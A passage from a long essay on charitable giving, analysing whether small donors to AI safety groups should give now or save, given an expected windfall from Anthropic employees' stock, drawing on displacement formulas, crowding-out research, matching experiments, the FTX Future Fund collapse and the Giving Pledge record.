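That last option has become harder to find. Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, which pooled gifts from about 2,000 people, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August. The latter's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and about $0.9 million in starting money, and is seeking donations. As of 1 November it had published none of its grants, so donors would have to rely on the judgment of the person in charge.

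### What if the new money moves slowly?

The windfall will take longer to reduce the value of small gifts if the number of grantmakers limits how much the field can spend. If funders continue to give $13 million per staff member and increase their staff by 30% in 2027, total giving will rise by 30%, to about $2.4 billion, however much stock Anthropic's employees have pledged. In the two-year model, with savings earning 4%, a dollar given now would then do 25% more good on the logarithmic curve, and 10% more on the square-root curve, than a dollar saved for next year. If total giving doubles instead, the advantages are 92% and 36%.

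A shortage of grantmakers therefore makes an ordinary gift less urgent, and makes a gift that pays for hiring or training more valuable.

The 30% forecast could easily be too low, because Coefficient more than doubled the money each grantmaker placed in 2026. Giving $160 million to one organisation takes far less work than giving $160,000 to each of a thousand, so a shortage of grantmakers limits the number of grants more than the number of dollars. Anthropic's employees can also give directly to charities they have heard of. Large, well-known groups could therefore receive new money soon after the lockup ends, while small and unfamiliar projects wait much longer for someone to look at them.

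Past donors give some reason to expect slow spending. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI's dangers and promise should make these donors move faster. American DAFs held more than $326 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and over a third of accounts make no grants in any given year.

Donors who care about several causes may also give to whichever is ready to use the money. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) lists expanding its research so that it can direct much more donor money as one of two main goals for the year. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. If AI safety groups are slower to prepare, some of the money that might have reached them could go to global health instead.

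### Does expected money change how people behave?

People in the field are already worried about fundraising from the prospective new donors. An adviser to major donors warned that each charity has an incentive to approach Anthropic's employees directly, but if hundreds do, all of them will have to pay fundraisers just to keep up. The employees, many of whom work very long hours, would have to sort through the pitches. Most employees the adviser had spoken to would rather pick a fund they trusted than evaluate charities themselves.

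Giving through funds would reduce the pestering, but it would also give the same few grantmakers control over more money. One reader objected that the existing funds think too much alike and that relying on them would mean fewer experiments. The reader was mainly concerned with animal charities, but thought the AI funds coordinated closely too.

The adviser had also seen charities misdescribe their work to suit a donor's interests, or ask for advice when they wanted money. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* raises the related fear that easy money attracts people who don't care about the cause. It quotes a 2022 warning about applicants who boasted that "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". The warning repeated talk from online groups, and nobody seems to have counted such applicants or added up what they received.

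A reader of that post suggested asking applicants to prove they had already done something useful on the problem that others had not. This would stop many pretenders, but also some sincere beginners who need the grant before they can do anything. Other funders avoid pretenders by not taking applications. Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals. This makes it harder for newcomers without contacts to get funded.

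Another commenter was more worried about established organisations keeping quiet than about students scamming free trips. Their staff might stop speaking in favour of a pause in AI development, and grantmakers might stop recommending pause groups to any of their clients for fear of annoying the ones who hold Anthropic stock. The commenter proposed that organisations disclose how much of their income comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, and that many of them also cap that income.

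One sceptic considered all this premature, calling the expected money wishful thinking and predicting that any new billionaires would manage their own giving, as Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn have done. Anthropic's listing has since made the money much more likely to arrive. The prediction about billionaires may still be right, but an employee with a few million dollars to give won't usually hire staff to investigate charities, and will have to rely on funds, friends and persuasive fundraisers.

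## How far would large new donors displace small gifts?

A small donor who gives $1,000 to a safety group after the windfall arrives may do less good than she would today, for either of two reasons. A large donor might have funded the same project without her, in which case her gift mostly saves the large donor money. Or no one else would have funded the project, but the better ones already have money by then and hers is weaker. Either can happen without the other, though people often conflate them when they say that small gifts will no longer matter. The first can happen while the field still has plenty of excellent projects to fund, and the second can happen even if donors never adjust their giving in response to one another.

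The two-year model dealt only with the second. It took other people's giving as fixed, whatever the small donor did. To bring in displacement, let d be the fraction of her gift that other donors offset by giving less to the same charity. As before, v is the good a dollar does at the charity. Here u is the good that the other funder does with a dollar it no longer needs to give there. Her dollar adds 1 − d dollars to the charity's budget and frees d dollars for the funder's next use, so it is worth

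(1 − d)v + du.

Suppose v is 1, the funder offsets 80% of her gift, and the funder's next use for that money is half as good. Her dollar is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If new donors then pay for the funder's better alternatives, and the value of its next use falls to 0.1, her dollar is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. That is less than half of what it was worth before, although she is supporting the same charity and it is doing the same work.

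Displacement reduces the good her gift does by d(v − u), which was 0.4 before the new donors came and 0.72 afterwards. If d were zero, the fall in u wouldn't have affected her. Displacement also wouldn't matter if the funder's next grant were as good as the one she replaced.

The value of u depends on the funder. A dollar that Coefficient saves may go to one of its marginal grants or wait in Good Ventures' account because nobody has time to place it. An Anthropic employee's dollar may sit in a DAF for years or pay for malaria nets. A small donor who cares about malaria should count the nets as a decent outcome, but one who cares only about AI safety should set u close to zero here.

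The formula also implies that a donor gets the full multiple of two to five that Coefficient quoted to outside funders only where Good Ventures wouldn't have paid. At the top of that range, v is 5 when u is 1. If Good Ventures would have offset half the gift, each dollar the donor gives achieves three times as much as a marginal Good Ventures dollar.

### Can a large funder cancel an early gift?

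A large funder can displace small gifts, but the timing of its reaction matters a lot. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good at a charity this year and 0.5 next year, when the windfall has doubled the charity's budget. The large funder's next use for a dollar does 0.4 units next year. If the funder reacts, it offsets 80 cents of each dollar a small donor gives. Ignoring interest, the small donor's dollar is worth the following:

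| When she gives | How the large funder reacts | Value of her dollar |
|---|---|---|
| This year | It doesn't | 1.00 |
| This year | It cuts next year's grant by 80 cents | 0.92 |
| This year | It cuts this year's grant by 80 cents and spends them elsewhere next year | 0.52 |
| Next year | It doesn't | 0.50 |
| Next year | It cuts next year's grant by 80 cents | 0.42 |

In the second row, the charity gains a dollar when money is scarce and loses 80 cents when money is plentiful. The gift mostly brings forward money that would have come anyway, but it keeps nearly all its value because the donor gave early to move money into the year when it was scarce. In the third row, the funder undoes most of that shift. It tops the charity up to a fixed target, so her early gift lets it give less this year and more later. A funder with spare staff could spend the 80 cents this year on something nearly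 as good, but Coefficient is short of grantmakers.

The second row assumes the windfall reaches the charity. If it doesn't, and a dollar there still does 1 unit of good next year, the same reaction leaves her gift worth 0.52.

Good Ventures' advisers have thought about this problem for more than a decade, though mostly for global health charities. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill the same funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell therefore had Good Ventures announce its grants before most individuals gave in December, instead of waiting until January to fill the remaining gaps.

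It also described a real case in which a donor told GiveWell in confidence of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total. If GiveWell had taken this gift into account, it would have recommended $1 million less from other donors, and the gift would have added nothing. SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million if the donor had kept the plan from GiveWell. They agreed on the midpoint, $6.8 million, which is a d of 0.5 in the formula. A donor with $1,000 can't negotiate like this, but she also has less reason to worry about being noticed.

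A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set out three policies a large funder could follow:

- "Funging", from "fungible", means waiting to see what individuals give and then filling the rest. Every gap gets filled, but d is close to 1.
- Matching means giving a dollar for each dollar from individuals. This rewards them, but it lets their choices decide how much the large funder spends and where.
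- Splitting means paying a fixed share of each gap, whatever anyone else does.

GiveWell chose splitting, recommending that Good Ventures pay for all of the most important funding gaps, which came to $24.9 million, and half of the other good ones, for a total of about $44.4 million. It feared that if Good Ventures filled every gap, individuals would learn to avoid the charities it liked. The rule lasted only a year, and from 2016 Good Ventures gave to these charities out of a budget that did not depend on the size of their gaps.

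Carl Shulman's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out that paying a fixed share of a funding gap protects small donors less than it seems to, because a need that nobody meets this year may remain next year. Suppose a charity wants to build up a reserve, and each January a funder pays half of whatever is still missing. If a small donor gives $1 in December, the funder gives 50 cents less in January, 25 cents less the year after, and so on until it has saved the whole dollar. The funder saves about 33 cents if only half of any unmet need carries over from one year to the next, and nothing if none does.

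An early gift is hardest for a charity's main funder to offset if the charity spends it before the funder's next look at the accounts, on something it would otherwise have gone without. A researcher's salary for this winter is an example, since nobody can pay for that work once the winter has passed. Money held in reserve carries over completely, so the funder can reduce its next grant by the same amount. This favours groups whose large grants were settled recently and for several years.

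A $1,000 gift can displace some of a foundation's $5 million grant even if the foundation rounds its grants. GiveWell said that its forecasts of other people's giving were rough and that it aimed for round numbers. But if a funder fills gaps completely and rounds to the nearest $100,000, a $1,000 gift has about a 1% chance of lowering the grant by $100,000, so on average the funder still saves $1,000. Small gifts avoid displacement only if the funder ignores individual giving when it sets the grant.

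### What happens to other giving when a charity wins a large grant?

Economists have studied crowding out for decades, usually by asking whether individuals give less after a government gives more. This research bears on whether other small donors will give less to AI safety groups once the windfall arrives, and on how the groups themselves will behave. It bears only indirectly on whether a large funder would change its giving in response to a small gift.

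Estimates of how government support affects private giving depend heavily on the method. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined earlier estimates, of which about two thirds showed private giving falling as government support rose (crowding out) and a third showed the reverse. Each extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by an average of 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with an average increase of 6 cents in real-world data.

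Neither average is a reliable guide. In a typical experiment, participants divide a small sum between themselves and a common pot, and the experimenter "taxes" them to pay into the same pot. They can see exactly how much the tax contributes, whereas most real donors have little idea how much public money a charity gets. The real-world average is flawed because events such as hurricanes bring in both grants and donations, which makes it look as if grants attract donations. When the economist Abigail Payne corrected for this in 1998, her estimate of crowding out rose from zero to about 50%. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* nevertheless concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out.

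In some ways, giving to AI safety is more like giving in a laboratory experiment. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking expect stronger crowding out where there are few donors and everyone can see the large contribution. A few funders supply most of AI safety's money, and many of its small donors read the same forums and know roughly who has received what. But participants in an experiment keep whatever they don't give, while a committed AI safety donor who passes over one group will probably give to another. The 64% figure could therefore be a fair guess at how far donors would withdraw from a newly rich group and still greatly overstate the loss to the field.

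De Wit and colleagues also note that there is little research on how foundations, companies and households affect one another's giving. They do cite two studies of American higher education in which governments cut subsidies to colleges that raised more private money. Small donors fear a similar reaction from large funders, though politicians seeking votes may react more readily than a foundation.

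The charity's own behaviour may matter as much as the donors'. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mostly in social services, housing and similar work. They corrected for events that move grants and donations together. A government grant of $1,000 reduced private donations by $727, and their estimates divide up as follows:

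- Donors gave $45 more in direct response to the grant.
- The charity spent $137 less on fundraising.
- The cut in fundraising cost it $772 in donations.

Counting the $137 saved, the charity was $410 better off. Donations fell because the charity had stopped asking for them, even though each dollar of fundraising was bringing in more than $5. When the sample includes other types of charity, donors' own decisions to give less account for up to 30% of the crowding out. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, offers the explanation that most charities set a target for the year and largely stop raising money once they reach it.

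If AI safety groups do the same, a small gift can displace other gifts without any funder reacting. A group that wants $800,000 and already has $799,000 will stop fundraising after her $1,000 and won't approach the next donor it would have asked. This has some benefit, because in a team of six the person raising money is often the person directing the research, who gets a few hours back. The $727 figure shouldn't carry over to these groups, because Andreoni and Payne left out charities that reported no fundraising costs, and a safety group may raise nearly all its money by writing to four or five grantmakers.

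Another study Andreoni describes is closer to the case of a small safety group. Britain's National Lottery gives grants of more than £60,000 for specific projects, after a panel has scored the applications. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined over 5,000 applications from 2002 to 2005, comparing winners with losers, including some with similar scores. Winning a grant did not reduce a charity's other income and seemed to increase it, most clearly for charities with incomes under £1 million. The benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award.

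The likely reason is that a grant makes a little-known charity more credible. Many AI safety groups are young and small, and outsiders find their work hard to judge, so a grant from a respected funder should help them in the same way. Redwood and METR are already well known and don't need this help. A grant could also discourage small donors if they distrust its source. De Wit and colleagues cite experimental evidence that business funding reduces individual donations, and suggest that donors may suspect corporate influence. Some small donors could have the same suspicion about a watchdog that depends on Anthropic stock.

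### Can large gifts raise small ones?

Fundraisers believe that large early gifts encourage other people to give, so they usually line up a few "lead gifts" before they announce a campaign for a new building. Andreoni argues that if a project has a high fixed cost and no single donor can meet it, everyone may rationally give nothing, because nobody wants to pay for half a building. A large first gift brings the total within reach. It also suggests that somebody with a lot at stake has checked the plans.

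List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested how money already raised affects giving. They wrote to 3,000 well-off households in Florida, asking each of six groups of 500 to help buy a $3,000 computer for a new university research centre. Two groups read that the centre had already raised 10% of the cost, two read 33% and two read 67%. The 10% groups gave $581 in total and the 67% groups gave $3,260. More than twice as many households gave in the 67% groups, and their average gift was about $40, compared with $15 in the 10% groups. The extra $3,400 of seed money in the 67% groups brought in $2,679 more from households, or 79 cents per dollar.

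A lead gift can also work without a fixed target. For *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) worked with the Bavarian State Opera on a letter asking its audience to donate to a project with disadvantaged children. They randomly assigned 14,000 people to four versions of the letter.

| What the letter said | Average gift from those who gave |
|---|---|
| No mention of a large donor | €74 |
| A donor has given €60,000 | €132 |
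| A donor will add 50 cents to each euro, up to €60,000 | €101 |
| A donor will add €1 to each euro, up to €60,000 | €92 |

About 4% of people gave in each version, and announcing the €60,000 lead gift did not significantly change that share, but it did lead donors to give larger amounts. Offering the same money as a match had a smaller effect, apparently because some people gave less themselves and relied on the match to make up the difference.

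Other trials found better results for matching. Karlan and List, in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, wrote to more than 50,000 past donors to an American nonprofit and found that a match raised donations, but that offering $3 per dollar worked no better than offering $1. Epperson and Reif (2019), in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, put the increase in donors' own giving at 19%. In most of the experiments they reviewed, a match raised people's own gifts or left them unchanged. Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, produced the newest pooled estimate, using 26 experimental papers. It implies that a one-to-one match raises what the charity receives, including the match, by roughly 120%. The match alone would double the total, so donors' own gifts rise by about a tenth. That estimate is probably too high, because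 Clochard and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results went unpublished.

Displacement also depends on who is giving. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* reports that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, because poor donors respond more to the price of giving.

The argument about fixed costs should hold quite well for a few dozen AI safety groups. The research group that needed $300,000 for a manager and recruiting before it could expand had little use for a lone gift of $5,000. If an Anthropic employee gave $250,000, ten such gifts would cover the rest, and each would do far more than it could alone. For projects like that, the windfall could make small gifts more valuable.

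The reassurance effect may not hold for AI safety donors. Opera-goers had no other source of information about the children's project, and the letter that announced the €60,000 also told them it wasn't enough. People who give to AI safety often compare organisations first, and many look for groups that are short of money. For them, news of a $70 million grant is a reason to give elsewhere. None of these experiments involved such donors, and most of the gifts were modest sums from people answering a letter. A safety group that wants both large and small gifts should probably copy the opera and state what its large grant doesn't cover.

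### How do AI safety funders treat other donors?

At least one of the field's main funders pays groups to find other donors. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, funders offer to match outside donations to a group at a set rate, such as two to one, up to a limit. The group has to opt in, and the match replaces some or all of the ordinary grant it might have got. The fund wants a wider range of donors in the field, and wants other people's judgement to partly decide how much each group gets. Judging by the opera's experience, an outright lead gift might bring in more from small donors, but it wouldn't serve the second purpose.

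A match counts as negative displacement in the formula. For a two-to-one match, d is −2, so a donated dollar is worth 3v − 2u. If v is 1 and u, the value of the funders' next use, is 0.5, the dollar is worth 2. A gift that is "tripled" therefore does less than three times as much good, because the matching dollars would have done some good elsewhere. If other donors would use up the whole match anyway, the donor adds only her own dollar.

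Some matches pay nothing until a charity raises a minimum amount. The fund offered a one-to-one match, up to $26,000, for donations to Modeling Cooperation, a small team that builds software for studying competition between AI developers. The match applied only if the team raised at least $10,000. If the team would otherwise stop at $9,900, a $100 gift brings in $10,000 from the fund, but it brings in nothing if the team would pass $26,000 anyway. The full match pays for seven months of the team's work, so ordinary people's donations can determine whether it continues.

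Open Philanthropy has also used matching. Before that, it supplied a substantial part of two funds' budgets and all of their parent organisation's operating costs, according to EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund.

The formula also covers Good Ventures' implicit match for grantees that limit any one funder's share. In that case d is roughly −1, so the gift is worth 2v − u. If v is two to five times u, the range Coefficient gives, the donor does 1.5 to 1.8 times as much good as her dollar would do by itself.

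A group that gains enough Anthropic employees as donors will lose this bonus. If those donors would also have filled the gap themselves, d could rise from −1 to 0.8. If u also fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the value of a dollar would drop from 1.5 to 0.28. Few gifts will drop that far in value, but a gift to a popular research group could drop a good part of the way.

The employees are less likely than a foundation to react to any particular gift. Thousands of people choosing separately can't top a charity up to a target, and most will never see its list of donors. They could still displace small gifts if they rely on a few advisers who publish how much each charity needs, or if a charity stops fundraising when it has enough. But their later gifts can't replace money that a charity needs for its February payroll, before the lockup ends.

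Benjamin Hoffman, a critic of GiveWell's rule, argued in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that Good Ventures' fair share should be larger because it was so much richer than the other donors. By that reasoning, small donors would have almost no share in AI safety. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, or about $690 each. That total was less than 0.3% of what the field's funders gave that year. If small gifts matter to a well-known group, it is usually because they are independent of the large funders or show officials that the group has public support, rather than because of the sum.

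Longview's grantmakers also estimated d, in effect, by considering how likely each group was to get the money from somebody else. Few small donors can do this for themselves. With the fund closing, a donor has to ask the group directly. She can ask which grant applications are pending, when its main funder will next review its budget, whether any funder limits the share of that budget it will cover, and what the group would cut next month without her gift. If the director has a good answer to the last question, probably nobody else was about to give that money.

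## What happened when large sums were expected before?

The last time AI safety groups expected a fortune was in 2022. The FTX Future Fund opened that February to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's staff planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year and said they could in principle give away $1 billion. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's grants stopped.

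### What did the FTX Future Fund promise and pay?

The fund's staff worked quickly. They accepted applications for three weeks, received more than 1,700 and funded 69. They also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically decided on a regrantor's proposal within 72 hours. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found 262 grants and investments worth $132 million in June archives of the fund's website. Only about $20 million of that was for AI.

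The FTX Future Fund had committed over $210 million by 1 September 2022, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). People expected the fund to supply as much as 40% of effective altruism's grants for the long-term future that year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

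The fund had committed $210 million by September. A press report from the time said it had paid out $90 million, which is 43% of that total and 9% of the $1 billion its staff had mentioned in February. More may have gone out in the last weeks, so both percentages could be somewhat low.

Many people changed their plans because of money they didn't yet have. One forum commenter later recalled people leaving jobs they had been donating from in order to start AI safety organisations. The commenter also guessed from memory, with a question mark, that perhaps hundreds of people made hard-to-reverse career choices they wouldn't have made without FTX.

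Small donors adjusted too. In October 2022, one was leaning towards giving to animal welfare instead of the Long-Term Future Fund, because the FTX fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were already giving so much to long-term causes. The reasoning was sensible at the time, but FTX collapsed the following month.

### What did the collapse do to grantees?

The fund's team resigned on the day of the bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

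Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund hadn't yet paid. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. Howcroft reports that Kettnaker couldn't find any and left on 1 February.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, and FTX's lawyers wanted to recover as much as possible for its customers. They had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. Molly reports in *FTX Examiner Report* that by the spring of 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The lawyers had decided that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000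 who had received letters asking for the money back.

Effective Ventures, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and several similar groups, paid back $26.8 million. Its *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* describes this as everything it received from FTX in 2022, a period well beyond the 90 days before FTX's bankruptcy. The deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Until then, some grantees couldn't be sure of keeping money they had received two years earlier.

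Groups that had never taken FTX money also suffered, because the fund's grantees now needed money from the same few funders. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Its *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people affected by the collapse to apply, but only on the usual terms, and warned that the standard for funding would probably rise.

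To decide how far to raise the bar for funding, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months and worked out which they could still afford. About 40% by value clearly passed, and another 30% would pass under certain conditions. Their middle estimate was that 55% would pass.

Open Philanthropy became stricter partly because FTX had collapsed, but the field had also grown, and a fall in the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had left Good Ventures with less to give. Open Philanthropy still expected its own spending on these causes to stay level or rise, so the change was largely due to many more good projects looking for money.

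### Who could pay for work that others had dropped?

In early 2023, nearly half of the work (by value) that Open Philanthropy had recently thought worth funding no longer qualified. Donors who still had money to give could fund projects of that quality.

Jaan Tallinn was one of the few large donors in that position. He doubled the budgets for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rapid grants, according to *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*. A commenter there explained that the fund's main budget wasn't growing and the extra money would come out of its next round. Tallinn could help quickly because he hadn't yet committed that money.

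Small donors had an opportunity too. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants twice after the collapse and was still paying out more each month than it received. In 2023 Open Philanthropy began adding $2 for every $1 that others gave the fund, so about $430,000 from other donors would bring in $1.3 million. One of the fund's managers thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He was asking for donations when he wrote this, but the higher bar makes his claim believable.

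Few small donors took the opportunity. In the five years before 2022, EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, had on average 36% more donors in December than in November. In 2022 it had only 6% more. By September 2023 it had fewer donors than in any month since November 2020. The scandal probably put many donors off, and others may have had less to give after a bad year for technology stocks and cryptocurrency. A donor with savings in Meta shares would have been poorer when charities most needed her money. Holding money back worked best for people whose savings didn't depend on the same companies as the large funders' wealth.

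It also mattered who held the money. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought things could have gone quite differently if much of the FTX money had been saved for later. Another pointed out that FTX's lawyers could have demanded it back, especially if it was unspent. A charity's reserve would have been no protection if it came from FTX, though an independent donor's savings were safe from such demands.

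These donors were lucky in their timing. Someone who had been saving since 2015 in case a major funder collapsed would have passed up seven years of giving before one did.

### How is Anthropic different from FTX?

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, after prosecutors accused him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers. Much of the wealth behind the Future Fund had never really been his. Anthropic publishes audited accounts, and investors set its share price every trading day. Its stock could still lose most of its value, but it is much less likely to become worthless within a week because of problems discovered in its accounts.

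The Future Fund also seems to have had no large endowment under its own control, so it could pay its grantees only while FTX's owners kept sending money. An Anthropic employee who gives stock to a donor-advised fund (DAF) can't take it back, and once the DAF has sold the stock, the cash is safe even if the company fails. Shares that employees have pledged but not yet given are more like the Future Fund's money. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the most similar, because it still belongs to the company.

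Most of the FTX money came from one man. Thousands of Anthropic employees will give separately, but they all hold the same stock. *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* concluded that any very rich donor whose wealth depends on a few companies is a risk, because the value of those companies can change quickly. That would have been true of FTX even without the fraud. Another forum commenter thought the fraud was weird, but the failure of a young, fast-growing, unprofitable company was "decidedly predictable".

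Even if Anthropic survives, a fall in its share price would be enough for charities to lose money they were counting on. A group that hires in January because it expects gifts from Anthropic employees in the summer takes much the same risk as Kettnaker did, unless it has reserves or another funder who would step in.

### What happened when the money did come?

The Facebook fortune that now pays for most AI safety work took years to reach the field. Facebook listed in May 2012, more than three years before GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures make the $44 million round of grants. Open Philanthropy first funded 80,000 Hours in 2017, five years after the listing. At the end of 2024, Good Ventures was still not quite spending at the rate its founders wanted. According to Pollard, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014.

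Those five years were a good time to support 80,000 Hours, because its future funder was already rich but hadn't started giving to it. Kaufman has good reason to regret not giving more then, though he has the benefit of hindsight. In 2012, a donor would have had to guess that Facebook money would pay for career advice, and then pick 80,000 Hours from all the small groups that might have received it. Donors today know more about what Anthropic's employees care about, but they still have to choose which group to support.

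Afterwards, GiveWell's splitting rule left part of the funding in global health for small donors to provide for a year. In AI safety, Good Ventures became the dominant funder. Small donors could still fund projects it had missed or wouldn't support, but they provided very little of the total.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave much faster. The creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him a large share of their coins, and the price soared in the spring of 2021. Within weeks he was giving the coins away. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a small nonprofit working on AI and other catastrophic risks, received a gift worth $665 million. That summer it announced a $25 million grant programme, about 4% of the gift. So even when a donor gives within weeks, most of the money can take years to reach the people who will use it. There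 is no good record of what happened to FLI's small donors, but FLI can't have had much need for their money after the gift.

Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, endowed the Navigation Fund with about $1 billion. The fund granted $4 million in its first year, or 0.4% of the endowment, and more than $60 million a year by 2025, or about 6%. Its effect on small donors is unrecorded, but $60 million a year spread across all the causes it supports is probably too little to displace many small donors.

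The Navigation Fund's pace gives a rough idea of how slowly the windfall might start. If Anthropic's employees and their DAFs paid out 0.4% of the $76 billion in pledges and matches in the first year, charities of all kinds would receive about $300 million. At 6%, they would receive about $4.6 billion. The employees could easily give faster than a new foundation, since a person can recommend a grant from a DAF without hiring anyone, but most have never given away millions of dollars.

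### Do rich people keep their promises to give?

The best evidence comes from the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signers promise to give more than half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Nobody can enforce this promise, as with the Anthropic founders' pledges.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, compared published estimates of American signatories' wealth with what it could find out about their gifts. Of the 22 who had died, 8 had given away at least half of their wealth, including charitable bequests.

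The researchers also found that 32 of the 57 Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year were still billionaires in 2025. Their combined wealth was nearly four times what it had been in 2010, or about 2.7 times after inflation. One living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had already given enough to keep the pledge. By value, about 80% of the original signatories' giving went to private foundations, which can take decades to spend it.

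Eight out of 22 is a poor record, but the sample is small, and researchers can't see every private gift or the final outcome of every estate. It is also weak evidence about living signatories. A 50-year-old signatory who has given nothing hasn't broken the pledge, because leaving the money in a will would be enough to keep it. That makes it hard for donors to time their gifts by these promises. If an Anthropic founder gives away 80% of his stock in 2060, he will have kept his word, but the gift won't have increased what an AI safety group could spend in 2028.

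Many signatories gave away billions and still ended up richer, because their investments grew faster than they were able or willing to give. The same could happen to Anthropic's founders if the company's stock keeps rising.

Commenters who know the effective altruism movement well disagree about whether the founders will give away their money. One who funds animal charities says he doesn't trust them, because people rarely give away fortunes even after saying they will, and because the founders have spent years distancing themselves from the movement. He offered an even bet that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027, counting only money already transferred.

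The bet's outcome would tell us little about whether Amodei will keep his promise. If the seven founders hold equal stakes and the stock is worth $120, $1 billion is only about 4% of what he has promised. Most of his shares could also still be under lockup in June 2027, so he might lose the bet even if he intends to keep his promise in full.

Others point out that several of the founders had ties to effective altruism long before they started Anthropic, and that some were early signatories of a pledge to give a tenth of their income. The sceptic accepted this as slight evidence in their favour, but not enough to change his mind. He thought much better of Anthropic's employees, some of whom have binding agreements to donate. Another commenter was less hopeful about either group, because he could think of very few people under 40 who had given away even millions after a windfall. He counted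 Moskovitz as a rare exception.

The Giving Pledge record supports the sceptics' view of the founders. It is less relevant to employees, who are mostly not billionaires and whose pledged stock will often be in a donor-advised fund within a year or two. The main question about employees is how long their donations will stay in the fund before going to charities.

AI donors might still give sooner than earlier donors, who had less reason to rush. Rockefeller and Carnegie built large institutions to work on the root causes of social problems, and the Gates Foundation brought a more data-driven approach to global health and poverty. Soskis, the historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that the "extreme peril" AI donors see in the technology, along with its promise, should make them give sooner. A donor who thinks the next five years will decide how AI turns out has little reason to set up a foundation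 that will outlive her.

The Future Fund's staff shared that sense of urgency and gave unusually fast. But the same belief that AI will soon transform the world can also lead donors to wait. Forethought's case for saving rests on it too, and an Anthropic employee who finds that case convincing could leave her DAF untouched for years.

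## How much should a donor bring forward when the windfall is uncertain?

FTX's grantees suffered because they planned around money that never came. A small donor who gives early takes a milder form of the same risk. If she gives away all her savings this December and the windfall doesn't arrive, she will have nothing left to give in a year when charities may need the money more. The two-year model leaves out this risk because it assumes she knows how much others will give next year.

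### A chance that the money never comes

Let p be the probability that the windfall reaches charities by next year. If it does, a charity's funding next year is Fw. If it doesn't, funding is F0. With logarithmic value, a dollar given now adds 1/F1, while a saved dollar grows to 1 + r and meets one of the two possible budgets. Giving now is better when

1/F1 > (1 + r)[p/Fw + (1 − p)/F0].

Set this year's funding at 1, let the windfall multiply it by ten, and let savings earn 10%, which is generous. Suppose funding would slip to 0.8 without the windfall. The two choices are equally good when

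1 = 1.1 × [0.1p + 1.25(1 − p)],

which gives p of about 30%. A donor who thinks the windfall is likelier than that should give now. If funding would fall to 0.5 instead, she needs to be about 57% confident. If it would stay at 1, a 10% chance is enough.

Once the windfall is large, making it larger barely changes these thresholds. Even an infinite windfall would only lower the 57% to 55%, because a dollar given after the large windfall would already do only a tenth as much good. The thresholds depend much more on what happens to charities if there is no windfall. The table shows how likely the windfall has to be for giving now to be better, if savings earn 4%.

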